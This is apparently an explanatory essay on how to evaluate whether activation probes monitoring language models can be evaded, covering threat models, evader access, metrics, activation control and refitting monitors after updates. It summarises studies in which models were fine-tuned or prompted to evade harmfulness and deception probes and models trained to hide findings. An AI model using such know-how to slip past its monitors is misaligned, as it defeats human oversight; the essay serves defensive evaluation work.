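# Threat-model assumptions in evaluations of probe evasion

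## Activation monitors and the claims drawn from evasion tests

An activation monitor flags unwanted behaviour in a language model by using the model's internal state instead of its text. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. A probe is a fairly simple classifier that takes these activations as input. Probes can often detect whether a request is harmful, a conversation has high stakes or an answer is deceptive. A monitor consists of a probe, a threshold on its score, and a response to cases above the threshold, such as blocking the request, passing it to a slower classifier or calling in a human.

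Probes add little computation because the model computes its activations anyway and only the probe itself is extra, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their findings informed the misuse probes that Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini, its language model. Anyone who relies on such a monitor needs to know how it can fail, and researchers have run many tests of whether a model or a user can evade one. Readers often draw stronger conclusions than these tests support, usually because the phrase "the monitor can be evaded" covers several different claims.

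### From activations to an alarm

To train a probe, an experimenter collects texts with known labels, runs them through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer and fits a classifier to them. The harmfulness probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), for example, learned from 750 harmful and 750 benign completions, and every token carried the label of its completion. The simplest probe is linear. It gives an activation h the score

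z(h) = w·h + b

where w is a list of learned weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a learned constant. In geometric terms w is a direction, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it.

The designer must also choose a rule for combining the token scores into one score for the whole text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six rules on Llama-3.3-70B, including the mean, the maximum, the last token alone and two kinds of weighted average. The last token alone did consistently badly, while the mean and the weighted averages did best on their data, where the stakes often depended on the whole conversation.

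The rule for combining token scores can determine whether a monitor flags a text. Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A harmful text of three tokens with activations (0.5, 0.2), (1.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.3) would have token scores of 0.3, 2.0 and −0.4. Their mean is about 0.6 and their maximum is 2.0, so with a threshold of 1.0, a monitor that takes the maximum flags the text and one that takes the mean doesn't. Taking the maximum would also raise the scores of benign texts that contain one alarming word, so a designer who changed the rule would have to reset the threshold.

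### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

Suppose the probe with mean pooling scores five harmful texts at 2.4, 1.7, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 (the last is the text above) and ten benign ones at 1.4, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.0, −0.1, −0.3, −0.6 and −0.9. At a threshold of 1.0, the monitor flags three of the five harmful texts, a recall of 60%, and one of the ten benign texts, a false-positive rate of 10%. A higher threshold lowers both figures, so recall means little without the corresponding false-positive rate.

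Many papers summarise a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) defines it as Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻), where S⁺ is the score of a bad case and S⁻ that of a good one. The toy data contain 50 pairs of a harmful and a benign text, and the harmful text scores higher in 46 of them, so the AUROC is 0.92. Changing the threshold or shifting all the scores by the same amount does not change the AUROC.

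| Toy monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1.0 | 60% | 10% | 0.92 |
| Threshold 1.5 | 40% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Threshold 1.0, every score 0.6 higher | 100% | 30% | 0.92 |
| Threshold 1.0, every score 0.6 lower | 40% | 0% | 0.92 |

Real monitors show the same gap between AUROC and detection rate. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on their test data it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. Gao reports a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 that detected 64.2% of bad cases with its threshold set to allow 5% false alarms. In a harder setting, where the monitor had to predict whether an AI agent would carry out instructions planted in a tool's output, it had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of 38 cases. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases before the test,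 so this result is weak evidence, but it illustrates that a monitor can rank cases well and still miss them at its alarm threshold.

### What counts as evasion

Evasion requires the monitored behaviour to occur while the monitor's score stays below its threshold. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that malware must likewise keep its malicious behaviour while evading a detector. A harmful program that no longer runs after being edited has not evaded the detector.

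Experimenters most easily neglect the condition on behaviour, because the monitor's score is readily available and behaviour must be measured separately. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, show why the score cannot replace that measurement. They trained models on preferences that a lie detector had helped to label. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point, and a detected lie −1. A model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by lying in ways the detector misses, so a count of alarms would not have distinguished the two outcomes. The same reinforcement-learning method led to both. In some runs the models deceived in more than 85% of their answers. They became honest in runs where the detector caught enough of the lies or where training kept the model close enough to a reference model.

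An ordinary miss also satisfies the definition. Two of the five harmful texts in the toy example score below 1.0, although nobody disguised them. An evasion test therefore needs the miss rate both before and after any pressure is applied. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for closer study missed 8.58% of plain requests for help with cyberattacks. When they altered the same requests with publicly known tricks for getting round safeguards, it missed 2.41%. The tricks made the requests easier to catch, but someone who saw only the second figure might report them as a small success.

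### Four claims that evidence must keep apart

To say that a monitor can be evaded may mean that an evading state exists, that some process can find one, that a given party can find one with given resources, or that evasion will arise in ordinary use. Each claim requires all the evidence for the one before it, and more. Gao orders claims in favour of monitors in a similar way. Good ranking on held-out cases shows that a probe can recover the information from the activations. To show that the probe adds anything, an experimenter must compare it with a detector that has the visible text. Calling the probe a working alarm requires, among other things, a threshold fixed in advance and a measured false-alarm rate. None of the four settings in Gao's audit met the requirements for a working alarm.

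A single verified case proves that an evading state exists, and at realistic thresholds a monitor's ordinary misses include such cases. In the study by McKenzie and colleagues, recall was 43%, so 57% of high-stakes cases fell below the threshold even though no one was trying to hide them. Proving that an evading state exists therefore gives a deployer little to act on. It is nearly impossible to prove by sampling that no evading state exists. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion.

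To show that a process can find an evading state, the experimenter has to run it and check what it produces. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fine-tuned models to lower the scores of harmfulness probes, with the aim of making the models safer. When the probes stayed fixed, the training loss based on their scores fell to zero, but harmfulness as measured by an automated judge stayed above 0.40 in every variant, so both conditions for evasion held. However, the process could change the model's weights and was trained on the probe's score, so its success is not evidence that a person who can only type prompts could evade the probes. It also did not hide harmfulness from every possible probe, since probes fitted from scratch still detected it.

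A claim about a given party adds that party's access, knowledge and budget, and a success rate within those limits. Security practitioners have found these details missing from much academic work. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers mostly subvert machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and they call for precise threat models driven by cost. A threat model specifies the evader's goal, knowledge, means and budget, and what the defender may do in reply. A search with full access and a large budget may find weaknesses that no customer could reach, and it may also distract from low-budget methods that work well enough.

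The tests by Kramár and colleagues come closer to supporting a claim of this kind. Their evader could only submit prompts. When another language model rewrote each cyberattack request once, the selected probe's miss rate rose from 8.58% to 42.46%. The experimenters used an automated rater to check that the monitored model's response was still harmful. The result is informative about a user with modest means, but it covers only one domain, one probe and one threshold, and it does not measure what share of real users would rewrite their requests to evade the probe.

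In ordinary use, the risk is the probability, over the traffic and model versions a deployer will actually have, that the behaviour occurs and the probe's score is below the threshold. For deliberate evasion, this probability depends on how many people try and how often they succeed. Evasion may also happen without anyone trying, when a routine update moves the activations away from those the probe was trained on. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that ordinary fine-tuning could degrade a fixed probe, and that probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the loss. Most of the information was still in the activations, but the old direction w no longer matched it.

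*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested frozen probes across 16 updates to public models, with thresholds set before each update to flag 1% of benign prompts. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 measurements, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one measurement it fell by at least half, which could let more harmful prompts through. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a deployer who checked only that figure would have missed these changes. The results make it plausible that a monitor will go wrong in ordinary use. They give much less support to the narrower prediction that harmful behaviour will start to pass unflagged, because most of the changes were towards too many alarms.

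### Two meanings of "white-box"

The literature on monitors uses "white-box" in two unrelated senses. McKenzie and colleagues call their probes white-box because they read the model's internals, in contrast to black-box classifiers, which see only text. In security research, the term describes what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system but may still be able to send queries. NIST places gray-box attacks between the two, for instance when the attacker knows the model and its parameters but lacks the training data.

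"White-box" can describe a monitor that reads the model's activations or an evader's access to the monitor, and the two vary independently. A customer who tries to get a harmful request past the probes on a commercial chatbot has black-box access to a white-box monitor. A developer who fine-tunes a model against a text classifier whose weights they have has white-box access to a black-box monitor. In a paper, "a white-box evaluation" could refer to either, so readers have to check what the evader could see.

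### The choices in every test

Anyone who designs an evasion test makes five choices, deliberately or by default, and together they determine which of the four claims the result can support.

1. The designer names the evader and states what that party can see and change.
2. The designer decides whether the monitor stays frozen, trained once and then left alone, or whether someone refits it on the changed model's activations.
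3. The pressure on the score comes either from an objective that directly rewards evasion or from a process with some other purpose.
4. A measurement independent of the monitor establishes whether the behaviour survived.
5. The designer fixes a false-positive rate for the threshold and an amount of effort for the search, since a monitor that flags half of all benign traffic, or one that faced only a few lazy attempts, is easy to make look strong.

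## Specify who might evade the monitor and what they can see

The evader in a test may be a person, a language model, or a training process that nobody designed to defeat the monitor. Evaders differ in what they know about the monitor, what they can change and what they learn after each attempt. Even a sound experiment may have little bearing on the deployment if its assumptions about these capabilities are wrong.

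| Evader | Knowledge | Means | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only user | Public descriptions of the system, if any | Wording of prompts | The model's replies |
| User who sees verdicts or scores | The same, plus whatever the verdicts reveal | Wording of prompts | A flag or a score after each attempt |
| Holder of the weights | The model's activations, and the probe too if it is public or has leaked | Private experiments of any kind, then prompts to the hosted copy | Anything a private copy can compute |
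| Someone who fine-tunes the model | Their own training data, often without the weights or the probe | Changes to the model's weights | Replies of the changed model, sometimes scores |
| The model itself | Text about monitors, from its training or the current conversation | Its choice of words and possibly its own activations | Usually none, unless verdicts appear in its context |
| Training process without intent | None | Changes to the model's weights | A loss or reward with another purpose |

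A deployer can unintentionally reveal a monitor's verdicts to users who would otherwise see only text. When a monitor blocks a request, the user learns that the score was above the threshold and can reword the request and try again. Silently sending flagged requests to a reviewer doesn't reveal the verdict. Scores reveal more than verdicts, because the user can see that a change has lowered the score even when the request is still over the threshold. A test should therefore give the evader the same feedback as the deployed system would.

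An evaluation should also state how many queries, how much computing power and how much time the evader has, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) does in its list of attacker limits. It should describe what the evader knows rather than rely on a label such as "gray-box", because sources define these labels differently. In that paper, a gray-box attacker may know the model's architecture but not its parameter values, whereas NIST's gray-box attacker may know both.

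### How much the evader knows about the monitor

The usual levels of knowledge come from research on image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting images that someone had altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. They tested each detector against three adversaries, following earlier work by Biggio and colleagues:

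- A zero-knowledge adversary attacks the classifier and is unaware of the detector.
- A limited-knowledge adversary knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge adversary also has the detector's parameters.

When the monitor is an activation probe, a user with zero knowledge does not know that anything reads the model's activations. A user with limited knowledge might have read that the provider trains a linear probe for harmfulness on a middle layer. A user with perfect knowledge has the model's weights, the probe's weight vector w and bias b, and the threshold.

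These differences can reverse a result. One of the ten detectors recognised 98.5% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. It failed every time against an attacker who knew its parameters, and the images needed only about 10% more distortion. All ten detectors failed against an attacker who targeted them specifically, and six were much less effective than their designers believed even against an attacker who knew nothing about them.

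Carlini and Wagner's levels also give an order for testing. An evaluator can start with a zero-knowledge attack and stop if the monitor fails, because more knowledge can only help the evader. If the monitor passes, the perfect-knowledge attack comes next. The limited-knowledge attack is informative only if the monitor passes the first test and fails the second.

Activation probes can fail even against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce what it would normally refuse) that aren't designed to evade them. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, tested a standard probe on four families of such jailbreaks. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the probe missed between 33% and 86% of the harmful responses, depending on the family. Jailbreaks of this kind had the opposite effect on Kramár and colleagues' probe, so an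 evaluator can't assume which way a jailbreak will move the score.

Security practitioners assume that the attacker knows the design of a defence. Cryptographers apply this assumption, known as Kerckhoffs's principle and dating from 1883, by publishing their algorithms and keeping only the keys secret. Carlini and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a defence algorithm to stay secret, even when the attacker has only black-box access. A defender can't check what attackers know or redesign a monitor every time a description leaks. For language models, companies often publish the design themselves. Aremu and colleagues note that anyone can download the most widely used text classifiers for harmful content and test prompts on an exact copy without the provider noticing.

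A defender may still keep some things secret, but Carlini and colleagues require that a secret be easy to replace if it leaks and that an attacker be unable to work it out by querying the system. An ordinary probe's weights don't meet these conditions well. Many providers host models whose weights are public. Anyone with a model's weights can collect labelled texts and fit a similar probe, because the direction w reflects how the model represents harmfulness. For the same reason, a provider who replaced a leaked probe with one fitted to new data would probably end up with a similar direction.

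Aremu and colleagues use a replaceable secret key to draw a random direction, then fine-tune the model so that its activations line up with this direction during harmful responses. Their attacker knows the whole method and has unlimited queries to the model and unlimited computing power, but does not have the key, cannot query the monitor and never sees a verdict. At a false-positive rate of 1%, such attackers evaded every other monitor in the comparison at least 79% of the time. The keyed monitor more than halved the evasion rate. This result depends heavily on verdicts staying hidden, which they would not if a provider used the monitor to block responses in real time.

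### What carries over from one level of access to another

Evaluators often test with more access than the evader they worry about would have, or with less. Let v(A) be the highest evasion rate that anyone could achieve with access A, and m(A) the rate that a particular test achieved. Apart from sampling error,

m(A) ≤ v(A)

because a test tries only some of the available options. If the strong evader can do everything that the weak one can, then also

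v(weak) ≤ v(strong).

If a white-box test evades a monitor 90% of the time, the highest evasion rate possible with white-box access is at least 90%, but the highest rate possible with weaker access could be anything from 0 to 100%. Results from weaker access do carry over to stronger access. If a user who can only send prompts evades the monitor 40% of the time, someone with those prompts and the weights can do at least as well.

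A good result for the monitor is harder to transfer to other evaders. If a white-box test evades the monitor only 5% of the time, the best possible white-box attack might still succeed 60% of the time, and a weaker evader's best attack 30%, because the test may have missed the methods that work. The 5% limits what a weaker evader can do only if the white-box search came close to the best possible attack. Carlini and Wagner reason that a black-box attack must fail where a white-box attack has failed, since it is strictly harder. This holds for the best possible white-box attack, but not for every attack an experimenter runs. Carlini and colleagues describe an exception in which a defence distorts the gradients that a white-box search follows towards a better attack. The search then fails, but an attacker who only sends queries and observes the answers may still succeed.

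A test with a stronger evader covers a weaker one only if it also includes the weaker evader's options. An experimenter who fine-tunes a model and then measures evasion on a fixed list of prompts has strong access but never rewords a prompt, and rewording prompts is the one thing a customer can do. The effect of a single rewrite on Kramár and colleagues' probe suggests that this omission could matter a great deal. To cover customers, the strong test should let the evader change the prompts as well as the weights.

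An experiment in a neighbouring field shows how loose the bound can be. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) took models that had undergone training to remove hazardous biological knowledge and tried to restore it, using five attacks that change only the prompt and six that alter the model's weights or activations. The original model answered 70% of the test questions correctly. After the most successful of the eight removal methods, accuracy was 26%. The best prompt attack raised it to 28%, and the best tampering attack to 66%.

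Across the models, tampering attacks gave cautious estimates of what prompt attacks could achieve, and success with some tampering attacks correlated with success through prompts. But for this model, the tampering result alone would have suggested that prompts could recover far more than they did. Tampering didn't always outperform prompting, either. On the original model, with nothing removed, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack 71%. These experiments measured hidden capabilities, not evasion of monitors, so they give a reason to measure the relationship for monitors but don't provide an estimate of it.

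### Why would someone with the weights evade a monitor?

White-box results matter when the weights are available to an attacker but someone else runs the monitor. They have little relevance to a person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because that person can leave out the provider's monitor instead of evading it.

When a provider hosts a model whose weights are public or have leaked, an attacker can look for evading prompts on a private copy and submit them to the hosted one. The prompts may not transfer, so a test should measure transfer on a version of the hosted system with its own probe and threshold. A provider may also monitor models that customers fine-tune through an interface. These customers can change the weights without seeing them, but the provider still controls the monitor. An insider who can influence the training data but not the monitoring code may be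 in a similar position, while one who controls that code can switch the monitor off.

White-box tests can also be used to find the worst case, whether or not a real person has such access. Che and colleagues compare this with designing buildings to withstand several times their expected load. The comparison supports testing beyond expected conditions, but engineers know how the extra load relates to the normal one. Nobody has established how much harder it is for a monitor to withstand a given white-box attack than a year of use by ordinary customers.

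### What the evasion experiments found

The main experiments on activation monitors cover most of the levels of access an evader might have. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) assumes white-box access. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) and *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) change the weights of the monitored model. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) and *Out of Context Obfuscation* examine models that have information about the monitor. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025) allows only black-box access. The table's last column gives the strongest of the four claims about evasion that each result supports.

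| Work | Access | Finding | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Full access to model and monitor | Recall of harmfulness probes fell from as much as 100% to 0% while 90% of jailbreaks still worked, although some types of probe resisted better. | A party with full access can find an evading state |
| Gupta and Jenner | Changes to the weights | Models evaded some monitors but did worse against those that combine signals from all generated tokens. | Some process can find an evading state |
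| McGuinness and colleagues | Changes to the weights | Fine-tuned models evaded safety monitors that they had not met in training. | Some process can find an evading state |
| *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* | The monitor's earlier verdicts | Off-the-shelf models did not evade the monitor unaided, but a model fine-tuned for the purpose did. | Some process can find an evading state |
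| *Out of Context Obfuscation* | Facts about the monitor | Models already trained to hide findings evaded a lie-detection probe only when they also had a concrete strategy and a strong incentive. | Some process can find an evading state |
| Blandfort and Graham | Black-box access with repeated feedback | Automated testing of one probe for high-stakes conversations found recurring kinds of misses and false alarms. | Some process can find an evading state |

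None of these results is evidence that evasion will arise in ordinary use. Blandfort and Graham's evader most resembles a customer, since it needed no gradients, fine-tuning or knowledge of the architecture. To draw conclusions about actual customers, a deployer would still need a success rate for a stated number of attempts, measured with the same feedback those customers receive.

Gupta and Jenner note that success with their method does not necessarily mean that a model could evade the monitor spontaneously, without a change to its weights, or that a jailbreak through the prompt would work. They add that if the method fails, the monitor may be robust, or the training may have been too difficult to optimise. Bailey and colleagues found that models that evaded monitors performed worse when writing database queries. An evader who needs the model to do difficult work may therefore gain less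 than a reader would infer from the recall figures.

### Capability and propensity to evade

When the evader is the model itself, an evaluator has to find out what it can do and what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) calls these capability and propensity. Related work, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), argues that the field has good models for measuring capabilities but has mostly recorded propensities as simple averages of some bias or tendency. For evasion, the two combine as

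P(evasion) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

If a model attempted evasion in one of every 1,000 relevant cases and succeeded in 40% of its attempts, evasion would occur in 0.04% of cases. An experiment that instructs or trains the model to evade makes it attempt evasion in all or nearly all cases, so the experiment measures only the success rate. A reader who took the resulting 40% for the risk in deployment would overestimate that risk by a factor of 1,000. A more strongly motivated model might attempt evasion in nearly every relevant case, and the risk would then be close to 40%.

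A model's failure to evade is also ambiguous, because the model may have been unable to evade or may not have tried. *SchemeArena* (2026), a benchmark for scheming by AI agents (covert pursuit of goals that their users do not share), addresses the same ambiguity with two kinds of test. One measures whether agents scheme of their own accord, and the other measures whether they succeed when given guidance. Evaluators could test evasion the same way. In one arm, they would instruct the model to evade and give it every reasonable form of help, and in the other they would give it only an ordinary task.

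The two experiments on models with information about the monitor show why both arms are necessary. In *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, the off-the-shelf models' activations shifted in the relevant direction, but not far enough to evade the monitor. This suggests a limited capability that might grow, and the paper recommends watching for it in frontier models. The model that did evade the monitor had been specially fine-tuned, so its success does not show that an ordinary model would acquire the skill. The experimenters also showed the model the monitor's verdicts directly, which a deployer can avoid doing. The paper lists both points as limitations.

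*Out of Context Obfuscation* started with three models that already had a propensity to deceive, having been trained to hide adverse findings about drugs in clinical reports. These models needed both a concrete strategy and a strong incentive to evade the probe, which is more reassuring than the bare finding that they could evade it. The paper warns that a scheming model could plausibly learn what it needs from its pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns, but this goes beyond what the experiment showed. The text would have to describe how the deployed probe or similar probes fail, and the model would also need a reason to use that information.

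### Does a white-box attack stand in for a model that would evade?

Researchers can't test future models today, so they may use a white-box attack as a substitute. The argument is that a sufficiently capable model with a reason to evade the monitor could do whatever an optimiser with full access can do. If so, a monitor that the optimiser defeats offers no protection against such a model.

The argument is sound for the worst case. When a model produces harmful output while the probe classifies its activations as harmless, the harmful behaviour evidently does not require the activations that the probe detects. Good behaviour from current models, however consistent, cannot rule out that possibility. A developer who wants a monitor to work against any model, including one much more capable than today's, has reason to give a white-box failure a lot of weight.

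As a prediction about a particular model, however, the argument also depends on the premises that the model can control its own activations, knows enough about the monitor, and has a motive to evade it. The first is the least obvious. A white-box attacker can optimise an input or alter the weights until the monitor's score falls. In deployment, the weights are fixed, and the tokens in the model's context determine its activations. The model therefore controls its activations, in the relevant sense, only if its existing weights produce different activations for the same words when the context gives it a reason to lower the score.

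Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, reported that models can control their own activations. They showed models sentences with labels that depended on the models' activations, and the models could then write a new sentence with a given label when asked. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, objected that a model could succeed by choosing suitable words. If the label tracks moral content and all the examples with label 1 describe kind acts, the model only has to write about another kind act.

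Aoki and colleagues kept the model's words constant by having it repeat the same sentence for 50 turns while it tried to raise a score it was given. The score rose with the probe's output in some sessions, fell with it in others, and was random in the rest. In their main illustration, the probe's output rose in all three conditions, so the rise was not evidence that the model could control it. Across four models and three datasets, they found some statistically significant effects, but these were small and inconsistent.

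*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations more directly. One model wrote sentences while the experimenters measured the activations of either that model or a different one. The most successful writer, Gemma-4-31B, moved its own scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale. It moved the scores of other models by similar amounts, so access to its own activations gave it no detectable advantage. When the experimenters held the sentence fixed, three of ten models still moved their scores in the right direction, but by no more than about 2 points.

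They then repeated the test with monitors for deception, falsehood and four other properties, using sentences that the monitors flagged. They compared the score change when models were told to raise the score with the change when models were told to lower it, measuring both against sessions with random scores. If the score rises by 3 points under the first instruction and by 2 under the second, the difference is +1, which is evidence of some control even though the model failed to lower the score. Only one of the eight models, Qwen3.5-27B, had a positive result, and it followed this pattern, with a difference of about 1 point. Averaged over the six monitors, no model lowered the scores as instructed. Letting the models reason before each sentence produced no lasting improvement, and telling them what the monitor detected made the results worse, if anything.

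The largest model in that study had 32 billion parameters, and the experimenters inserted the flagged sentences into the models' replies. A larger model that had itself decided to deceive might behave differently. Because the sentences were fixed, the test also excluded word choice, which is how models moved the scores most. A deployed model can choose its words, at least as far as the task allows, so an evaluator who treats the model as an evader should also run tests with free wording and check that the unwanted behaviour still occurs.

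Experiments that name a concept instead of giving a score provide more favourable evidence that models can control their activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums while it wrote an unrelated sentence, and its activations shifted towards that concept. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, turned this design into a benchmark and tested 25 open-weight models. Every model could strengthen a concept when instructed to, and nearly all could adjust its strength in steps. When told not to think about the concept, most could reduce the signal to the level expected if the concept had not been mentioned, but not below it.

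For most of the models, probes with a false-positive rate of 1% caught nearly all the trials with an instruction to think about a concept. They caught only 5% to 21% of the trials with an instruction not to. Kowalski and colleagues describe this as evasion in simple tasks. It is weaker than evasion of a safety monitor, because the model copies a neutral sentence and nothing it does depends on the concept. If a model isn't thinking about bread, a probe for thoughts of bread is correct when it doesn't flag the trial. To evade a deception monitor, a model would have to weaken the signal while still deceiving.

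A reader of *Measuring activation control in LLMs*, the team's post about the benchmark on the forum LessWrong, also objected that the model may simply represent its task, for instance as "bread is the topic to avoid". This could leave a trace that the probe for bread does not pick up. One of the researchers replied that such a representation was within the spirit of what they wanted to measure. An evaluator could test for this trace by fitting another probe to distinguish trials with the instruction to suppress from trials without it. If that probe succeeds, the attempt at suppression is detectable.

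The argument from white-box attacks also depends on control growing with general capability, and the evidence for this conflicts. In Kowalski and colleagues' benchmark, control did not increase with model size. The small and relatively old Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, and newer models scored lower within most families. But control increased during the training of two Olmo models, from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pretraining to about 0.4 at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Baldelli and colleagues' experiments, the models with some control were all recent, while the older Qwen3 models had none. The two studies measure different skills, since one gives the model a named concept and the other gives it a number to work from. Evaluators therefore have to measure control in the model they are testing, because neither its size nor its release date reliably predicts it.

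The deployer partly controls what the model knows about the monitor, and can keep verdicts, scores and probe weights out of the model's context and training data. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the deployer still should not rely on the model being ignorant of the monitor's general design, because the model's pretraining data may include published research on probes.

The white-box experiments provide the least evidence about motive, because the experimenters supply the goal. Kowalski and colleagues' instructions also supply it, and in the discussion of their post one of the researchers remarked that using such control naturally, in the course of another task, would be closer to propensity than to capability. To measure propensity, an evaluator could give a model tasks in which the unwanted behaviour sometimes occurs unprompted, vary whether the context mentions a monitor, and compare the monitor's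 recall on the cases where the behaviour occurred. Lower recall when the context mentions a monitor would be evidence of a propensity to evade that did not come from instructions.

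## Decide whether the monitor stays fixed or is refitted

A threat model also states what the defender may do after the model's activations change. A test with a frozen monitor suits a deployer who won't change the monitor. If the deployer refits it after every update, the same test measures the failure of a monitor that has already been replaced.

### What the defender can do

Keeping the monitor fixed takes no work. Moving the threshold takes little, because the defender only has to run benign texts through the changed model and pick the score that, say, 1% of them exceed. This restores the false-positive rate without any examples of what the monitor should catch, but the defender won't know the recall at the new threshold.

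Realignment corrects the activations and leaves the probe unchanged. The defender runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and the updated model, pairs the two activations of each text, and fits a matrix A that maps the new activation h′ close to the old one. The frozen probe then gives the score w·Ah′ + b. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, routine updates degraded the probe in 111 of 216 test cases, and realignment repaired all 111. Recovering half of the lost AUROC counted as a repair, which is a lenient standard, but the privacy monitors, which had degraded most, returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Probes retrained on labelled data recovered a median of 98% of the loss.

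None of those updates was an attempt to evade the monitor. Realignment assumes that the old activation still describes a text correctly, and deliberate changes may violate this assumption. If an update teaches the model to deceive on prompts it used to answer honestly, the fitted map pulls the new activations towards the old, honest ones.

A defender can also build a probe that depends less on one model's coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each text by the angles between its activation and those of a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. The angle between activations u and v is arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)). To move the probe to a new model, the defender only has to run the anchors through that model, without labels. The probe loses some accuracy when it is moved. On BeaverTails, a dataset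 of prompts for testing safety, the AUROC averaged 0.949 when the probe stayed on its own model and 0.864 on a different model, even with a procedure for choosing the most transferable probe. On one set of trivia questions, the average fell from 0.891 to 0.725, although probes fitted directly to the new model did well.

Refitting the probe requires labelled examples of both classes. The defender can run old labelled texts through the changed model, or collect and label what the changed model writes, which is slower but closer to the text the monitor will run on. Updating the probe throughout training also requires control of the training run. A provider controls its own fine-tuning runs, but not those of someone who trains a private copy.

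| Option | What the defender runs through the changed model | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the monitor | Nothing | None |
| Move the threshold | Benign texts | Confirmation that the texts are benign |
| Realign activations | Texts that the old model also processes | None |
| Use an anchored probe | The anchor texts | None for the new model |
| Refit once afterwards | Good and bad texts | Both classes |
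| Update throughout training | Good and bad texts, after every training step | Both classes |

Whichever option the defender chooses, checking that the monitor works afterwards takes labelled bad cases.

### Shifts, turns and merged clusters

A two-dimensional example shows which changes each option can repair. Suppose that all bad cases start at (2, 0) and all good cases at (−2, 0). Let w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so the score is the first entry of the activation, and suppose the monitor flags any score above 0.

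| Change | Bad cases | Good cases | Frozen recall | Frozen AUROC | Refitted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Shift by (−3, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−5, 0) | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Quarter turn | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 0% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Merger | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After the shift, the bad cases score −1 and the good ones −5. The monitor flags nothing, but its AUROC is still 1. A new threshold of −3 restores perfect detection.

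After the quarter turn, every case scores 0, so all pairs tie, the AUROC is 0.5, and no threshold can separate the classes. A refitted probe with w = (0, 1) separates them perfectly, and realignment also works because the matrix A can turn the activations back. An anchored probe still works without any repair, since turning all the activations together leaves the angles between them unchanged. But it would fail after the shift, because the angle between the two clusters, measured from the origin, falls from 180° to 0°.

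The merger is the only one of these changes that defeats the refitted linear probe. The frozen probe gives the same readings after the turn as after the merger, even though the turn destroyed no information and the merger destroyed all of it. An experimenter who reports only that a frozen probe failed therefore can't say whether the model has hidden the behaviour from every probe or just from that one.

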